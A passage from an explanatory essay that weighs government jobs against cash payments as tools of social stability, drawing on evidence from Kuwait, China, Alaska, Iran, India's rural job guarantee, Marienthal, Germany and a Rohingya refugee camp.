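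Kuwait shows some signs of change. In 2024, for the first time in ten years, more of the new jobs Kuwaitis took were with private firms than with the government. The IMF attributes this partly to slow government hiring and many retirements, and recommends a cap on government hiring and a smaller pay premium for government jobs. But the share of working Kuwaitis in the public sector has barely changed since late 2025. Despite its headline, Arab Times' *Kuwaitis Favor Private Sector Over Government Employment* (2025) reports that more citizens had applied for government jobs that year (about 10,500) than for private ones (6,200).

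Hertog (2020), in *Reforming wealth distribution in Kuwait*, proposes replacing some subsidies and government hiring with an unconditional cash grant for adult citizens. People could then take a private job without losing their share of the oil money. In one version from his slides, cutting energy subsidies by 1.8 billion dinars a year would pay for monthly grants of 60 dinars for each government employee, about 213 for every other adult and 72 for each child. The 213 dinars are worth about $700, half of the $1,400 gap between public and private pay, so a Kuwaiti choosing on income alone would still prefer the government job.

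In 2017 Saudi Arabia introduced the Citizen Account, which Strategy&'s *Redefining the social contract* describes as a cash replacement for some subsidies. Unlike Hertog's grant, it is means-tested. The number of Saudis in private jobs has grown from about 1.7 million around 2019 to some 2.4 million in 2025, helped by quotas that require firms to employ citizens. Some firms have met their quotas by paying Saudis who do no work, which moves idle posts from the state's payroll to private ones.

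### Why a politician may prefer a job to a cheque

Robinson and Verdier, in *The Political Economy of Clientelism*, argue that politicians prefer to reward supporters with public jobs because neither side can easily believe the other's promises. A politician who offers money for support has no reason to pay after winning, and a supporter can accept the offer and then back someone else. No court will enforce the bargain, so each side needs its own reason to keep it.

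Suppose, with invented numbers, that a man earns 600 dinars a month in a private job. Politician A offers him a government post at 1,000 dinars a month for a four-year term. If A's rival, B, wins, B will give the post to somebody else. So if A wins, the man gains 400 dinars a month for 48 months, or 19,200 dinars. He prefers B's policies, and would pay 5,000 dinars to see them adopted.

| What A offers | What the man gains if A wins | Whom he backs |
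|---|---|---|
| A post paying 400 dinars a month more than his private job | 19,200 dinars | A |
| A promise of 400 dinars a month in cash, which A has no reason to keep | Nothing he can count on | B |
| 400 dinars a month for everyone, fixed by a law that B would also keep | Nothing extra | B |

Politician A has a reason to keep his promise of a job to a supporter, provided that the work is useful. Suppose the work is worth 1,100 dinars a month to A and the going wage is 600. A worker paid 600 could idle without fear, because he could replace a lost job at the same pay. A has to pay more, say 1,000 dinars, to get any effort, and giving the job to a supporter costs him nothing extra. The supporter then has a reason to stay loyal, since he loses the extra 400 dinars a month if A loses power.

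On the same figures, A might not welcome a thriving private sector. If private pay rose to 900 dinars and the post still paid 1,000, the man would gain only 4,800 dinars from A's victory, so he would back B.

One vote rarely decides an election, so the argument works best for someone who can deliver many votes, such as a tribal or party organiser. The argument also explains overpaid jobs better than useless ones. If the post produced nothing, A would save 1,000 dinars a month by breaking the promise, and a promised job would be no more believable than promised cash. A might still keep the promise to be trusted at the next election, but that is also true of a promise of cash.

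Patronage of this kind explains only part of what happens in Kuwait. The Economic Research Forum argues that the government and most members of parliament wanted to keep the economy in public hands to control patronage. But politicians cannot easily use a government job to reward particular supporters when four in five working citizens have one and hardly anyone loses it. For most Kuwaitis, an ordinary post is closer to a right of citizenship, though promotions and the best posts may still depend on connections.

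### Do state employees protest less?

Depending on the state for a salary may make people more cautious about opposing it, even if their jobs are secure. In *State Dependency and the Limits of Middle Class Support for Democracy*, Rosenfeld (2020) used employment histories from 27 post-communist countries. She found that under autocracy a career in the state sector reduced support for democracy, especially among middle-class professionals. According to a review of her book, *The Autocratic Middle Class*, middle-class people were generally more likely than others to favour democracy, but in authoritarian states this was true only of those with private-sector jobs.

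Rosenfeld also studied the Russian protests against election fraud in 2011 and 2012, comparing people at the demonstrations with the wider population. Professionals who worked for the state were less likely to protest, even after she allowed for their political views. She estimated that another 90,000 people would have turned out if state-employed professionals had protested at the same rate as those in private firms.

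People who already like a government may be more willing to work for it, and statistical controls can only partly correct for that. If the effect is real, it does not depend on make-work, because many of these employees were teachers, doctors and others with useful jobs.

Evidence from Syria's 2011 uprising suggests that whether state jobs reduce protest depends on the kind of job. *Paper-Pusher or President's Guard?* combined interviews with state employees and data on where security installations were. Areas with many public employees had less protest only if they were near such installations, where more of the employees worked in repression. Elsewhere, high civilian employment was not associated with less protest. A Gulf king who hired 60,000 policemen might therefore see less protest than if he had hired 60,000 clerks.

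### State firms and ethnic unrest in China

Chinese state-owned firms are 20% to 50% less productive than private ones, according to research cited in *State Employment as a Strategy of Autocratic Control in China* (Wen, 2022). Wen argues that the government keeps them partly because they can hire people who might otherwise cause unrest. Her study is among the most direct modern tests of whether a government creates jobs to prevent unrest.

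The threat she studied came from Xinjiang, a north-western region where some Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people, wanted independence. She looked at cities in 17 other provinces between 2002 and 2009. Officials there might have feared that the conflict would spread, although it did not. She left out Xinjiang because violence there could close firms and job losses could cause violence.

Wen asked whether state firms in counties with more Uyghurs hired more minority men in the year after many violent incidents in Xinjiang. Suppose that after a violent year the share of minority men in state jobs rises by three percentage points in counties with more Uyghurs and by one point in counties with fewer, a difference of two points. Among everyone else, the share rises by 1.5 and 0.5 points, a difference of one point. Subtracting the second difference from the first leaves one point, which a national boom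 or a local hiring drive open to everybody would not explain.

Her data contained 224,412 survey records. In a year with a typical number of incidents, a county whose Uyghur share of the population was one standard deviation higher had 0.48 percentage points more of its minority men working in state firms and 0.33 points fewer in private firms. Minority men there also earned 742 yuan (about $100) more a year. There was no clear change for minority women.

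Wen describes the 0.48 points as 22.6% of minority men's state employment, but she seems to have divided by their share of all state-firm workers, which was about 2%. About 63% of the minority men in her survey already worked for state firms, so a 0.48-point rise would increase their state employment by less than 1%.

Several checks support the pattern itself. Incidents in the following year, which could not have influenced earlier hiring, had no clear effect. The local share of Hui, another mostly Muslim people, whom the government considered less of a threat, also had no clear effect. Wen shuffled the counties' Uyghur shares at random 500 times, and only 5.1% of the shuffles produced as large a rise in state hiring as the real data. The figure for the fall in private employment was 24%, so that result is less secure.

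The main reason for doubt is that so few Uyghurs lived in these places, averaging about four in every 10,000 residents even in the counties outside Xinjiang that had any. The survey recorded whether someone belonged to a minority but not which one, so Wen could not check directly whether Uyghurs got the jobs. When she used households that bought no pork as a rough proxy for Uyghur households, state hiring still rose, though the estimate was less precise.

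If the result holds, fear of unrest explains it better than relief or economic stimulus does, because neither would single out minority men in those counties and years. Wen also finds that state firms took on workers after floods and when export demand fell, but this is weaker evidence for fear of unrest, because a government concerned only about hardship might have wanted the same.

The study cannot show whether hiring prevented unrest, because Wen deliberately chose places where the feared violence did not occur. It does provide evidence against the idea that the jobs worked by keeping people busy, since a fall in private jobs largely offset the rise in state jobs, leaving no clear increase in the number of minority men at work. Any calming effect probably came from better pay or closer ties to a state employer.

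The government also used cash. Relief payments to minority men rose in the same places and years, and rose more than ten times as much for men without jobs as for men with them. Wen suggests that jobs have practical advantages over transfers, because a manager can see who turns up, while officials cannot easily check a claimant's other income. In one survey in Liaoning province, 80% of people receiving unemployment insurance had other income that should have disqualified them. She also thinks the Chinese public may see men of working age as undeserving of handouts.

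Finding people jobs could also lead to unrest. In June 2009 a fight at a toy factory in Guangdong killed at least two Uyghur workers, whom officials had helped recruit in Xinjiang. In Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital, protests over the killings turned into riots in which nearly 200 people died. The government later relied much more on surveillance and mass detention in Xinjiang, and also recruited many Uyghurs into the police.

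### Cash in Alaska and Iran

Alaska began putting part of its oil revenue into a savings fund in the 1970s. Since 1982 it has paid nearly every resident, including children, the same yearly dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 in recent decades. Governor Jay Hammond wanted Alaskans to have a stake in the fund so that they would stop politicians from spending it.

The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu estimated how the dividend affected work by comparing Alaska with a weighted mix of other states whose employment had followed a similar path before 1982. The dividend had no clear effect on the share of people with jobs, but the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points, or about 17%. Some people probably cut their hours, while others found work because their neighbours spent their dividends in local shops. A family of four might receive $6,000 a year, too little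 to live on, so the result is weak evidence of what people would do with a payment large enough to replace a wage.

Alaska's dividend has been hard to cut. In 1999 more than 80% of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on government. Governor Bill Walker halved the payment in 2016, and Mike Dunleavy won the next election after promising to restore it. Augustus had expected politicians to compete in the same way over Rome's grain. Politicians can win votes by promising a bigger dividend, but because it goes to everyone, they cannot reserve it for their supporters.

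Iran began its payments in December 2010, when President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad's government cut subsidies for fuel, electricity and bread. The price of petrol rose at least fourfold. Almost everyone could receive 455,000 rials a month, about $45 at the time. Together, a typical household's payments came to more than a quarter of its income. The government deposited the first payments in people's bank accounts before the price rise and let them withdraw the money once prices had gone up. The economists Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei found no sign that recipients worked less overall, though people in their twenties may have worked somewhat shorter hours.

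Iran gave people cash before it raised petrol prices in 2010, and there was little protest, although crowds had burned petrol stations over rationing three years earlier. In November 2019 the government raised petrol prices again, by at least 50%, without warning and before paying the compensation it had promised. By then inflation had wiped out most of the value of the original payment. Protests spread across the country, and security forces killed hundreds of people. The contrast suggests that cash can prevent unrest over a particular loss if it comes first and is large enough. But Iran also had many police on the streets in 2010, and by 2019 American sanctions had made people poorer.

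### Jobs in one place, money in another

Regime type does not explain why some governments chose cash. Alaska, a democracy, and Iran, which is not one, both paid it, while Kuwait had an elected parliament for most of the time it was filling its ministries. Administrative capacity does not explain much today either. Iran's payments reached more than 70 million people within months, and Kuwait could pay every citizen in 2011. Capacity may have mattered more in the 1950s and 1960s, when Gulf governments had few records of their subjects and needed people to staff new ministries.

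The reason for the policy seems to matter more. Alaska had a windfall to save, while Iran wanted to raise prices and needed to compensate people. Saudi Arabia's Citizen Account began for a reason similar to Iran's. In all three places, people received the money on top of their wages and didn't have to give up a job for it. The Gulf governments began by handing out public jobs, and families came to plan around them. Replacing those jobs with cash would mean asking young people to accept much less than their parents got. A government that shared income from AI as a dividend from the start would not face that problem.

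## India's rural job guarantee, and whether jobs reduce violence

In 2005 India's parliament gave every rural household the right to 100 days of paid manual work a year. The work, such as digging ponds at the minimum wage, was much less attractive than a desk job in a Kuwaiti ministry, but it was open to about 70% of India's more than one billion people. The program began during a Maoist insurgency, and the government introduced it in some districts before others, so researchers can test its effect on violence more directly than they can for the WPA or Soviet full employment.

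### What the guarantee promised and delivered

The guarantee had no means test. According to *Guns and butter* (Khanna and Zimmermann, 2017), rural households could apply at any time of year if their members were willing to do manual work. Each household's members shared the 100 days, and the state owed applicants an allowance if it did not find them work within 15 days. As in Ireland in 1846, hard work at low pay was meant to put off people who did not need the help. The programme started in 200 mostly poor districts in February 2006, added 130 in April 2007 and covered the rest of rural India from April 2008.

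About 75 million households got some work in 2020–21, when the pandemic sent many migrants back to their villages, and nearly 58 million did in 2024–25. In both years they averaged around 50 days each, half of what the law promised. Some families needed only a few weeks' extra pay, but many could not get work when they asked for it. Using a national survey from 2009–10, Puja Dutta and colleagues at the World Bank calculated that about 45% of rural households wanted work from the programme and only a little over half of these got any. Rationing was often most severe in poor states, where people had the greatest need for the jobs.

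Officials also stole wages. The economists Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar found that when the state of Orissa (now Odisha) raised the programme's daily wage in 2007, workers received none of the increase, although officials billed the government for it.

Most of the work involved water and soil. In 2008–09, 46% of projects were for water conservation, 20% for irrigation on land owned by lower-caste people, 18% for land development and 15% for roads. The value of these projects is less clear. Krushna Ranaware and colleagues checked more than 4,000 of them in Maharashtra and reported in 2015 that 87% existed and were working. About 90% of the users they interviewed called them at least somewhat useful, though people who use a project are likely to view it favourably. But the government admitted in the Press Information Bureau's *Viksit Bharat* (2025) that monitoring in several states had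 found works missing and spending that did not match physical progress.

The government also listed the use of machines on labour-intensive projects as a fault. This suggests part of the labour was make-work, as on many WPA projects, even where the pond was useful. But machines could also be a sign of fraud, since a contractor could dig the pond in a day and claim wages for workers who were never there.

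### The law that replaced it

In December 2025 parliament replaced the guarantee with a new law, VB-G RAM G, which raised the promised work from 100 days a year to 125. The law also lets states pause the work for a total of 60 days a year during sowing and harvest, so that farmers can find labourers. The Press Information Bureau lists "prevention of wage inflation" among the benefits to farmers.

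The larger change is in who pays. The central government used to pay all the wages of unskilled workers and most of the cost of materials, and its spending rose with demand for work. It now gives each state a fixed allocation, and a state that spends more must cover the excess itself. Most states must pay 40% of the cost, while north-eastern and Himalayan states pay 10%.

The government estimates the total annual cost at 1.51 trillion rupees (about $17 billion when the law passed), of which the states would pay about 556 billion. Sangeetha G (2026), in *VB G RAM G*, puts the states' share lower, at 353 billion rupees, which is still four times what they had been paying.

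That budget would not pay for 125 days of work for everyone who has been using the programme. If three-fifths of it goes on wages, it would pay for about 2.8 billion days at the new average wage of 327 rupees a day, reported in Prokerala's *VB-G RAM G Act kicks in nationwide with 10 pc hike* (2026). That is enough to give 22 million households 125 days each, or to give the 58 million households that worked in 2024–25 48 days each. The legal right remains, and the states still owe an allowance to people they turn away, but a state short of money has a strong reason to discourage applications.

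The new law took effect on 1 July 2026, and the 2005 Act lapsed the same day. In late October, Odisha Diary's *Viksit Bharat–G RAM G* (2026) cited the government's press office in describing the law as in force. States and workers have objected to parts of it, according to The News Minute's *What changes as VB-G RAM G replaces MGNREGA*. The law has not yet been through a full farming year, so nobody knows how many days of work people will actually get.

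### The Maoists and the cost of rebelling

India's Maoist rebels, also called Naxalites, have fought the state since 1967, mainly in the forests of the east and centre. In 2006 the Home Ministry believed they had about 15,000 members and were active in 160 districts. The prime minister, Manmohan Singh, called them the country's biggest internal security challenge.

The government hoped that the job guarantee would reduce this violence, and it put 32 badly affected districts into the first phase regardless of how poor they were. Fear of unrest influenced where the programme began, but it explains much less about the programme as a whole, which later covered peaceful districts too. Women did 58% of the work in 2025–26, whereas a government mainly worried about guerrillas would have hired more young men.

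Economists who expect jobs to reduce rebellion usually rely on opportunity cost, meaning what a person gives up by choosing one thing over another. A man who joins the rebels gives up his wage, so if wages rise, fewer men should join. If *N* men might join, and a share *F*(*w*) of them would rather work at wage *w*, the number of rebels is *N* × (1 − *F*(*w*)). Suppose 1,000 men might join and 94% prefer work at 100 rupees a day, so the rebels get 60 recruits. If a wage of 150 rupees raises the share to 97%, they get 30.

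In this theory, the prospect of losing the income deters him. An unconditional payment would therefore work less well if he could keep collecting it while living in the forest, though it might still make him less desperate.

*Do Working Men Rebel* (Berman, Callen and colleagues, 2009) questions two assumptions often made in the theory that jobs reduce violence, namely that rebellion is a full-time, low-skilled job and that rebels are short of recruits. Many villagers in Maoist areas help one side or both part-time, as guides or informants, and sometimes switch sides.

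Another theory is about information. Guerrillas can survive against a stronger army only if villagers do not report them. If a programme convinces villagers that the state will help them, they may talk to the police. Violence should eventually fall, but it may rise at first as the police raid camps and the rebels punish suspected informers.

A programme can also bring in money that people fight over. The economists Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas found that rural violence in Colombia fell when the price of farm goods rose, which fits the opportunity-cost idea that better-paid labourers are harder to recruit. When the price of oil rose, violence increased in the areas that produced it, because there was more to steal.

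Rebels also need money to take advantage of cheap labour. In *Targets of Violence*, Oliver Vanden Eynde found that Maoists in India attacked more civilians after poor rains between 2005 and 2010. He argues that they wanted to stop hungry villagers from selling information to the police. But attacks on security forces increased only in districts where the Maoists could raise money from important minerals. Elsewhere, a bad harvest probably made recruits cheaper but also left less for the rebels to tax.

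### Jobs after a bad monsoon

In *Can workfare programmes moderate violence*, the economist Thiemo Fetzer (2014) compared how violence in each district responded to the monsoon before and after the guarantee arrived. His evidence covers 2005 to 2014 and ten states with a history of Maoist insurgency, according to SabrangIndia. He found that less rain meant more violence before the guarantee, but this relationship disappeared afterwards.

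He also found evidence of how this happened. For each 1% fall in rainfall, farm output fell by about 0.45% and participation in the programme rose by about 0.46%. Before the guarantee, a bad monsoon also lowered farm wages, especially at harvest. Under the guarantee, wages held steady, so even labourers who never joined the programme were better protected.

In the published version, *Can Workfare Programs Moderate Conflict* (2020), Fetzer describes the programme as insurance with an "indirect pacifying effect". This explanation is convincing because people turned to the programme in the same conditions that had previously led to violence. But the programme could break the link between rain and violence without reducing average violence. If a district used to have 16 attacks in years after a drought and 10 in other years, and now has 13 every year, drought no longer affects the number of attacks,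 but the average may not have fallen.

The insurance may also have made harvests less stable. Taraz (2022), in *Public works programs and agricultural risk*, found that crop yields became more sensitive to poor rain after the programme arrived. She suggests that labourers left the fields for public works in dry years, and that farmers took more risks because they had something to fall back on. Families' incomes could still have become more stable, so her result is compatible with Fetzer's.

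### Where the state could deliver, and where it could not

Aditya Dasgupta, Kishore Gawande and Devesh Kapur compared how the long-run level of violence changed in districts that got the guarantee at different times, so that a national rise or fall would not distort the result. They built a record of attacks from local-language newspapers, which are more likely than the national press to report a killing in a remote village.

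Dasgupta and colleagues (*International Organization*, 2017) found a large long-run fall in Maoist violence under India's rural job guarantee, but only where the local state could run the programme. The fall was concentrated in Andhra Pradesh, a southern state that was unusually good at providing the work.

This is what we would expect if jobs mattered, because a job that exists only on paper gives nobody a reason to stay out of the fighting. But a state that can run a jobs programme well can often police well too. Andhra Pradesh had an elite police unit, the Greyhounds, trained to fight Maoists in the forest, which was already driving them out of the state when the guarantee began. The programme's staggered start helps to separate its effect from that of policing, but not completely if the police were also concentrating on the poor, violent districts that got the jobs early.

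### A more violent first year

Khanna and Zimmermann found that the programme increased violence at first. They used the rule the government had followed to choose the early districts. Each state got a quota based on its number of poor people and was supposed to fill it with its least developed districts. If the quota was ten, the tenth district on the list got the guarantee in 2006 and the eleventh had to wait, though the two were almost equally poor. Any sudden difference in violence between districts just above and just below the cutoff is therefore probably due to the programme.

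Politicians did not always follow the list, which correctly predicts 83% of the first-phase decisions. Khanna and Zimmermann corrected for this by using a district's place on the list to predict whether it had the programme. They left out the 32 districts the government had chosen because of Maoist violence.

Their estimates for the first year range from 0.55 to 0.75 extra deaths per district each month. The average in Maoist-affected districts was 0.44. The statistical uncertainty is large, with a 95% range of about 0.05 to 1.1 for their simplest estimate.

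They convert the result into about 914 extra deaths in the year, which is too high to be a real count because their data contain only 2,030 deaths over 39 months, or about 625 a year. The estimate seems to come from applying the effect near the line to some 120 districts, many of them far from it. The finding that violence rose is more believable than the estimated number of deaths.

Police started many of the additional attacks, and most of the additional dead were Maoists. There is also some evidence that Maoists attacked civilians more. The increase began almost as soon as the programme did, before officials had provided many jobs, so higher incomes could not have caused it. Khanna and Zimmermann think that the promise of work persuaded villagers to give the police information, and that the Maoists then took revenge on suspected informers. Police-initiated attacks rose more in states that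 ran the programme well, which supports this explanation.

Khanna and Zimmermann consider a fight over loot less likely because the Maoists did not greatly increase their attacks on the police. But the increase was large in proportion, at about 0.025 attacks per district each month, compared with an average of 0.028. Ponds and embankments are hard to steal, and there were no recorded attacks on worksites, but rebels may have wanted to control places where they expected government money to arrive. Khanna and Zimmermann acknowledge that they cannot rule this out.

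### How all three findings could be right

The results conflict less than they seem to, because Khanna and Zimmermann studied the first 14 months, while the other researchers studied effects over several years. The invented numbers below show how the number of attacks in a typical district could fit all three findings.

| | Attacks in a normal year | Attacks after a drought |
|---|---|---|
| Before the guarantee | 10 | 16 |
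| First year of the guarantee | 15 | – |
| Later years, where officials provide the work | 6 | 6 |
| Later years, where they mostly do not | 10 | 11 |

Khanna and Zimmermann would find the rise from 10 to 15. Fetzer would find that drought led to one extra attack or none, down from six. Dasgupta, Gawande and Kapur would find a lasting fall in violence only where officials provided the work.

These changes could plausibly form a sequence in which the promise of jobs brings the police more information, the raids that follow kill many Maoists, and the weakened rebels then find it harder to recruit in dry years because villagers have other work. Khanna and Zimmermann seem to accept something like this, writing in a later essay, Sustainable Security's *Development for Peace* (2017), that the programme "has helped reduce conflict dramatically". But nobody has followed the whole sequence in the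 same districts, and Khanna and Zimmermann's method cannot be used to do so, because the districts just below the line soon got the programme too.

If the sequence is right, the job guarantee helped to end violence partly by making the state more effective at using force. A government that judged the program by the number of deaths after one year would have concluded that it had failed.

### Unemployment and attacks in three other wars

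American commanders in Iraq also believed that jobs would keep young men out of the insurgency. Berman and colleagues tested this idea by matching unemployment surveys with records of attacks on government and allied forces. The data covered 99 districts of Iraq at three dates between 2004 and 2007, about 365 Afghan districts in 2008 and 2009, and the provinces of the Philippines in seven years between 1997 and 2006. They compared each place with itself over time, adjusting for nationwide changes.

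In all three countries, higher unemployment went with fewer attacks. The evidence was strongest in the Philippines and weakest in Afghanistan, but together the results make it very unlikely that attacks generally rose with unemployment. Attacks that killed civilians showed no clear relationship with unemployment. The working paper's estimate of the effect's size in Iraq cannot be right, because it implies that a one-point rise in unemployment would cut attacks by three times their average number.

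The result is surprising because fighting destroys jobs, which should make unemployment and attacks rise together. Berman and colleagues suggest that checkpoints and blast walls may have stopped both insurgents and trade. Informants may also have accepted less money when work was scarce. The researchers tested these explanations by looking at the share of attacks that killed no civilians, assuming that insurgents under pressure have to use cruder methods that are more likely to kill civilians. In crowded areas, this share was lower when unemployment was high, as both explanations predict. They could not tell from their data which was correct.

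The results from Berman and colleagues show that a government cannot use local unemployment to predict where insurgents will attack. Berman and colleagues warn that this does not mean creating jobs causes violence. The results also leave open whether unemployed men were more likely to rebel than employed ones, because the data are for districts, not individuals. If jobs did keep some men from fighting in these wars, policing and information mattered more.

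### Former fighters in Liberia

An experiment in Liberia provides better evidence about individuals. Christopher Blattman and Jeannie Annan (2016) followed about 1,100 men, mostly former fighters from the civil wars that ended in 2003. Many were mining illegally or occupying rubber plantations. A charity offered a randomly chosen group of them a few months of farm training and counselling, then tools and supplies to start farming.

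Fourteen months after the programme ended, men who had accepted the offer were earning more from farming and spending about a fifth less time on illegal work. During the research, a war broke out in neighbouring Côte d'Ivoire, where recruiters were looking for experienced fighters, and the men in the programme showed less interest in going.

Because of a supplier problem, some men did not receive all their farm supplies and were told to expect cash later. These men reduced their illegal and mercenary activities the most. They had no more work than the others, but they risked losing the money if they left for the war. Blattman and Annan had not planned this comparison, so it is less secure than the main result. It is still evidence that men stay out of trouble because they have future income to protect, rather than because they are busy.

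The programme also differed from a public works scheme because it helped men to farm for themselves, and its benefits could last after the charity had gone. A month of digging on public works would have paid them for that month but given them little reason to stay peaceful afterwards.

### When jobs calm a place

A job seems most likely to prevent violence when it replaces lost income and people expect to be able to get it again. India's guarantee did this in dry years. A permanent post that pays the same every year would help less in bad years, when rebels find it easiest to recruit, unless the family had saved some of the wages.

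Cash could have provided the same insurance, but the government would have needed to know whose income had fallen. Most rural Indians have no payslip, and a labourer who loses three weeks' work leaves no record. With a job guarantee, people who need money identify themselves by turning up, and spending rises in the villages that need it without anyone measuring the harvest. This is a good reason to require work in a poor country with few records, but a weaker one where the government can already see people's earnings or intends to pay everyone.

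Jobs will do less to reduce violence if the rebels are few, committed and well funded. India had about 15,000 Maoists among several hundred million villagers, so nearly everyone who used the guarantee would have stayed peaceful without it. The programme could still have helped by persuading a few potential recruits to stay at home or a few neighbours to inform on the rebels. But a government that wanted only to stop the insurgency could have targeted the money much more narrowly.

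The 2025 law may weaken the feature that Fetzer thinks prevented violence. Under the old rules, central spending rose when a drought sent more people to the worksites. Now, unless the central government grants disaster aid, a state that has used up its allocation must pay for the extra work itself, just when drought is reducing its revenue. The works can also stop at harvest, when a failed monsoon used to push wages down most.

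## Paid work compared with money alone: Marienthal and a refugee camp

India's job guarantee gave people work and wages together, so its results can't show whether the same money would have done as much without the work. Several studies of people without jobs come closer to separating the effects of work and money. Most of them measured wellbeing, not unrest, but the oldest was designed to find out whether long unemployment makes people revolt.

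### The unemployed of Marienthal

Marienthal, a settlement near Vienna, grew up around textile mills in the nineteenth century. It was a stronghold of the Social Democrats, and Migrant Knowledge (2020) describes its busy workers' clubs, its library and its avid newspaper readers. The factory closed in 1930, and almost three-quarters of the population then depended on government support, according to Marcus in *Austria*. Otto Bauer, the Social Democrats' leader, suggested that a group of young researchers study the village to settle a debate about whether prolonged unemployment made workers apathetic or revolutionary.

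The researchers began in late 1931 and gathered information on all 478 families. They wrote down life histories, collected records of meals and asked people to fill in time sheets. They also added up the cost of what children wished for, which averaged 1.50 schillings in Marienthal and four schillings among children elsewhere. Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel published the results in 1933 as *The Unemployed of Marienthal*.

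The researchers found that the villagers had become apathetic. Lazarsfeld reported that they left their political organisations even when membership cost nothing, and ignored even free newspapers. McMurry wrote in 1933 that subscriptions to the party's main newspaper fell by 60% between 1929 and 1931. One local political leader said he used to read it until he knew it inside out, but now threw it away after a glance, although he had far more time. Oeser added that 88 out of 100 men carried no watch and that people were late even for meals. The researchers classed 69% of families as resigned, 8% as broken and 23% as unbroken.

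Marienthal is a serious problem for Pliny's idea that empty days lead to trouble. The men there had a grievance, long experience of organising and nothing to do all day, yet they withdrew from politics. They had been most active when they still worked at the factory.

The study is limited because the villagers had become poor as well as idle, and there was no similar village with a working factory to compare them with. The book mentions no collective protest, but that doesn't prove there was none. *Resiliency or Resignation* (Clavey, 2019) argues that later readers have largely overlooked the study's political origins, which matter here because a socialist party had a stake in the findings.

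Other evidence from the period is mixed. *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (Kasy and Lehner, 2025) cites a 1938 review of more than 100 studies of the unemployed, which also found apathy rather than radicalism. But Lazarsfeld co-wrote that review, so it is not fully independent. In the same years, unemployed Americans marched and fought evictions. In Austria, Social Democrats fought the government in February 1934, and Nazis murdered the chancellor that July. *When Austrians ate dogs* (Mitchell) quotes two political scientists who thought high unemployment among the young had produced "niches for political radicalization". Most unemployed people may give up on politics while a small, mostly young minority turns to extremism, and a government could have good reason to fear that minority.

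### What a job supplies besides pay

Marie Jahoda wrote most of the Marienthal book, according to the University of Graz's *The Marienthal Factory & Workers' Settlement*. Later, in Britain, she tried to explain why losing a job did so much harm. She argued that a job does five things besides paying a wage: it gives the day a structure, brings people into contact with others outside the family, involves them in a shared purpose, gives them a recognised place in society and keeps them active.

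She called these benefits latent because employers provide them without meaning to. A man who hates his job still has to get up for it and talk to the people there. If she was right, money alone would not make up for a lost job. But a club, a church or a course of study might, if it supplied the same five benefits and people kept attending.

### A job guarantee in the same place

In October 2020 the public employment service of Lower Austria began a job guarantee in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal. Residents who had been unemployed for at least nine months could join. After about eight weeks of training, they got help finding a subsidised job with a private employer, and a new social enterprise offered jobs to those who did not find one. Pay started at the minimum that unions and employers had agreed for each occupation, around €1,500 a month, less than half the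 local average wage. People had to attend the training to keep their benefits. They were free to turn down the job, but nobody did.

The programme ran until March 2024. Of 112 eligible people, 80 found work, 45 of them at the social enterprise. Its workers, who included carpenters, tailors and gardeners, restored furniture, looked after public gardens and helped elderly residents. A 60-year-old man who had sent more than 600 job applications catalogued Marienthal's history for the local museum. Little of this work relief looks like make-work, because the organisers sought tasks the town needed and the enterprise earned some money from customers.

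Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner, who helped design the programme, sorted the first 62 participants into 31 pairs of similar people. One member of each pair, chosen at random, started four months before the other. In February 2021, when only the early group had jobs, its members' income averaged €1,280 a month, compared with €888 for those still waiting. On scales from 0 to 1, the early group scored 0.73 for wellbeing and 0.68 on a questionnaire based on Jahoda's ideas, compared with 0.58 and 0.57 for the waiting group. Anxiety, depression and physical health showed no clear change.

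The questionnaire also covers financial strain, which accounts for nearly a third of the difference in its scores. Among Jahoda's five benefits, social recognition clearly improved, and the improvement in activity was almost as clear. Time structure, social contact and shared purpose also improved, but by amounts that could be due to chance in a survey of 43 people. Kasy and Lehner nevertheless conclude that the job guarantee had large positive effects on all five.

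The researchers also compared participants with long-term unemployed people in three similar towns. A year later, the participants still scored higher on the questionnaire and on social status, though not clearly on social inclusion. This evidence is weaker because only about 30% of people in the other towns answered the survey. The effect on unemployment is more certain. Long-term unemployment nearly disappeared in Gramatneusiedl, while short-term unemployment did not rise compared with a weighted average of similar towns. The guaranteed jobs therefore don't seem to have displaced ordinary ones.

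The Austrian study had no group that received the extra money without a job. People in work had 44% more income than those still waiting, and this may explain some of their greater wellbeing. Kasy and Lehner doubt that the extra income, about €390 a month, could explain such large effects, but they could not test this.

### Germany's basic income pilot

A German experiment tested the opposite policy, money without work. A randomly chosen group of people aged 21 to 40 who lived alone received €1,200 a month for three years, whatever else they earned. *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), a brief by Kasy and Lehner for Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, reports that the payments had essentially no effect on whether people had jobs. A small shift towards part-time work cost the state about €90 a month per recipient in lost taxes and social insurance contributions, or 7.5% of the payment.

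Recipients' mental health and satisfaction with life improved a great deal, and much of the gain lasted after the payments stopped. They saved more, gave more away, slept more, spent more time with friends and reported a greater sense of purpose. The Germans seem to have gained some meaning and social inclusion, which is some evidence against the brief's own argument that a basic income does not by itself promote either.

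The brief suggests that jobs help people who have been out of work for a long time, while cash helps people with fewer disadvantages. This may be right, but the two experiments differed in too many ways to establish it. The Germans received three times as much extra money as the Austrians, and most of them already had jobs, with whatever benefits Jahoda thought jobs provide. Several recent trials of guaranteed income in the United States and Canada found weaker effects on mental health or none. The brief attributes the difference to how generous and predictable the German payments were.

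The brief also gives newer estimates for the Austrian job guarantee, with a net public cost of about €220 per participant per month and a gain in participants' income of €153. On those figures, the programme is worth the money only if the work or its output is worth at least another €67 per participant per month.

### Work and cash in a refugee camp

The best direct comparison of work and money comes from the Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh. Around 780,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim people, fled ethnic cleansing in Myanmar in late 2017. They cannot legally work in Bangladesh. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) report an eight-week trial with 745 adults aged 18 to 45, about a third of them women. Only 11% of participants had worked in the previous month. The researchers randomly assigned whole camp blocks, with five participants in each, to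 one of three groups.

| Group | People | What they did | Weekly pay | Change in wellbeing index compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 415 | A part-time job and a short weekly survey | 450 taka ($5.30) on average | +0.21 |
| Cash | 165 | The survey only | 450 taka | +0.06 (could be chance) |
| Control | 165 | The survey only | 50 taka | – |

The 450 taka was a lot of money in the camps. It was more than twice the average participant's savings, and probably at least doubled what a person could consume in a week.

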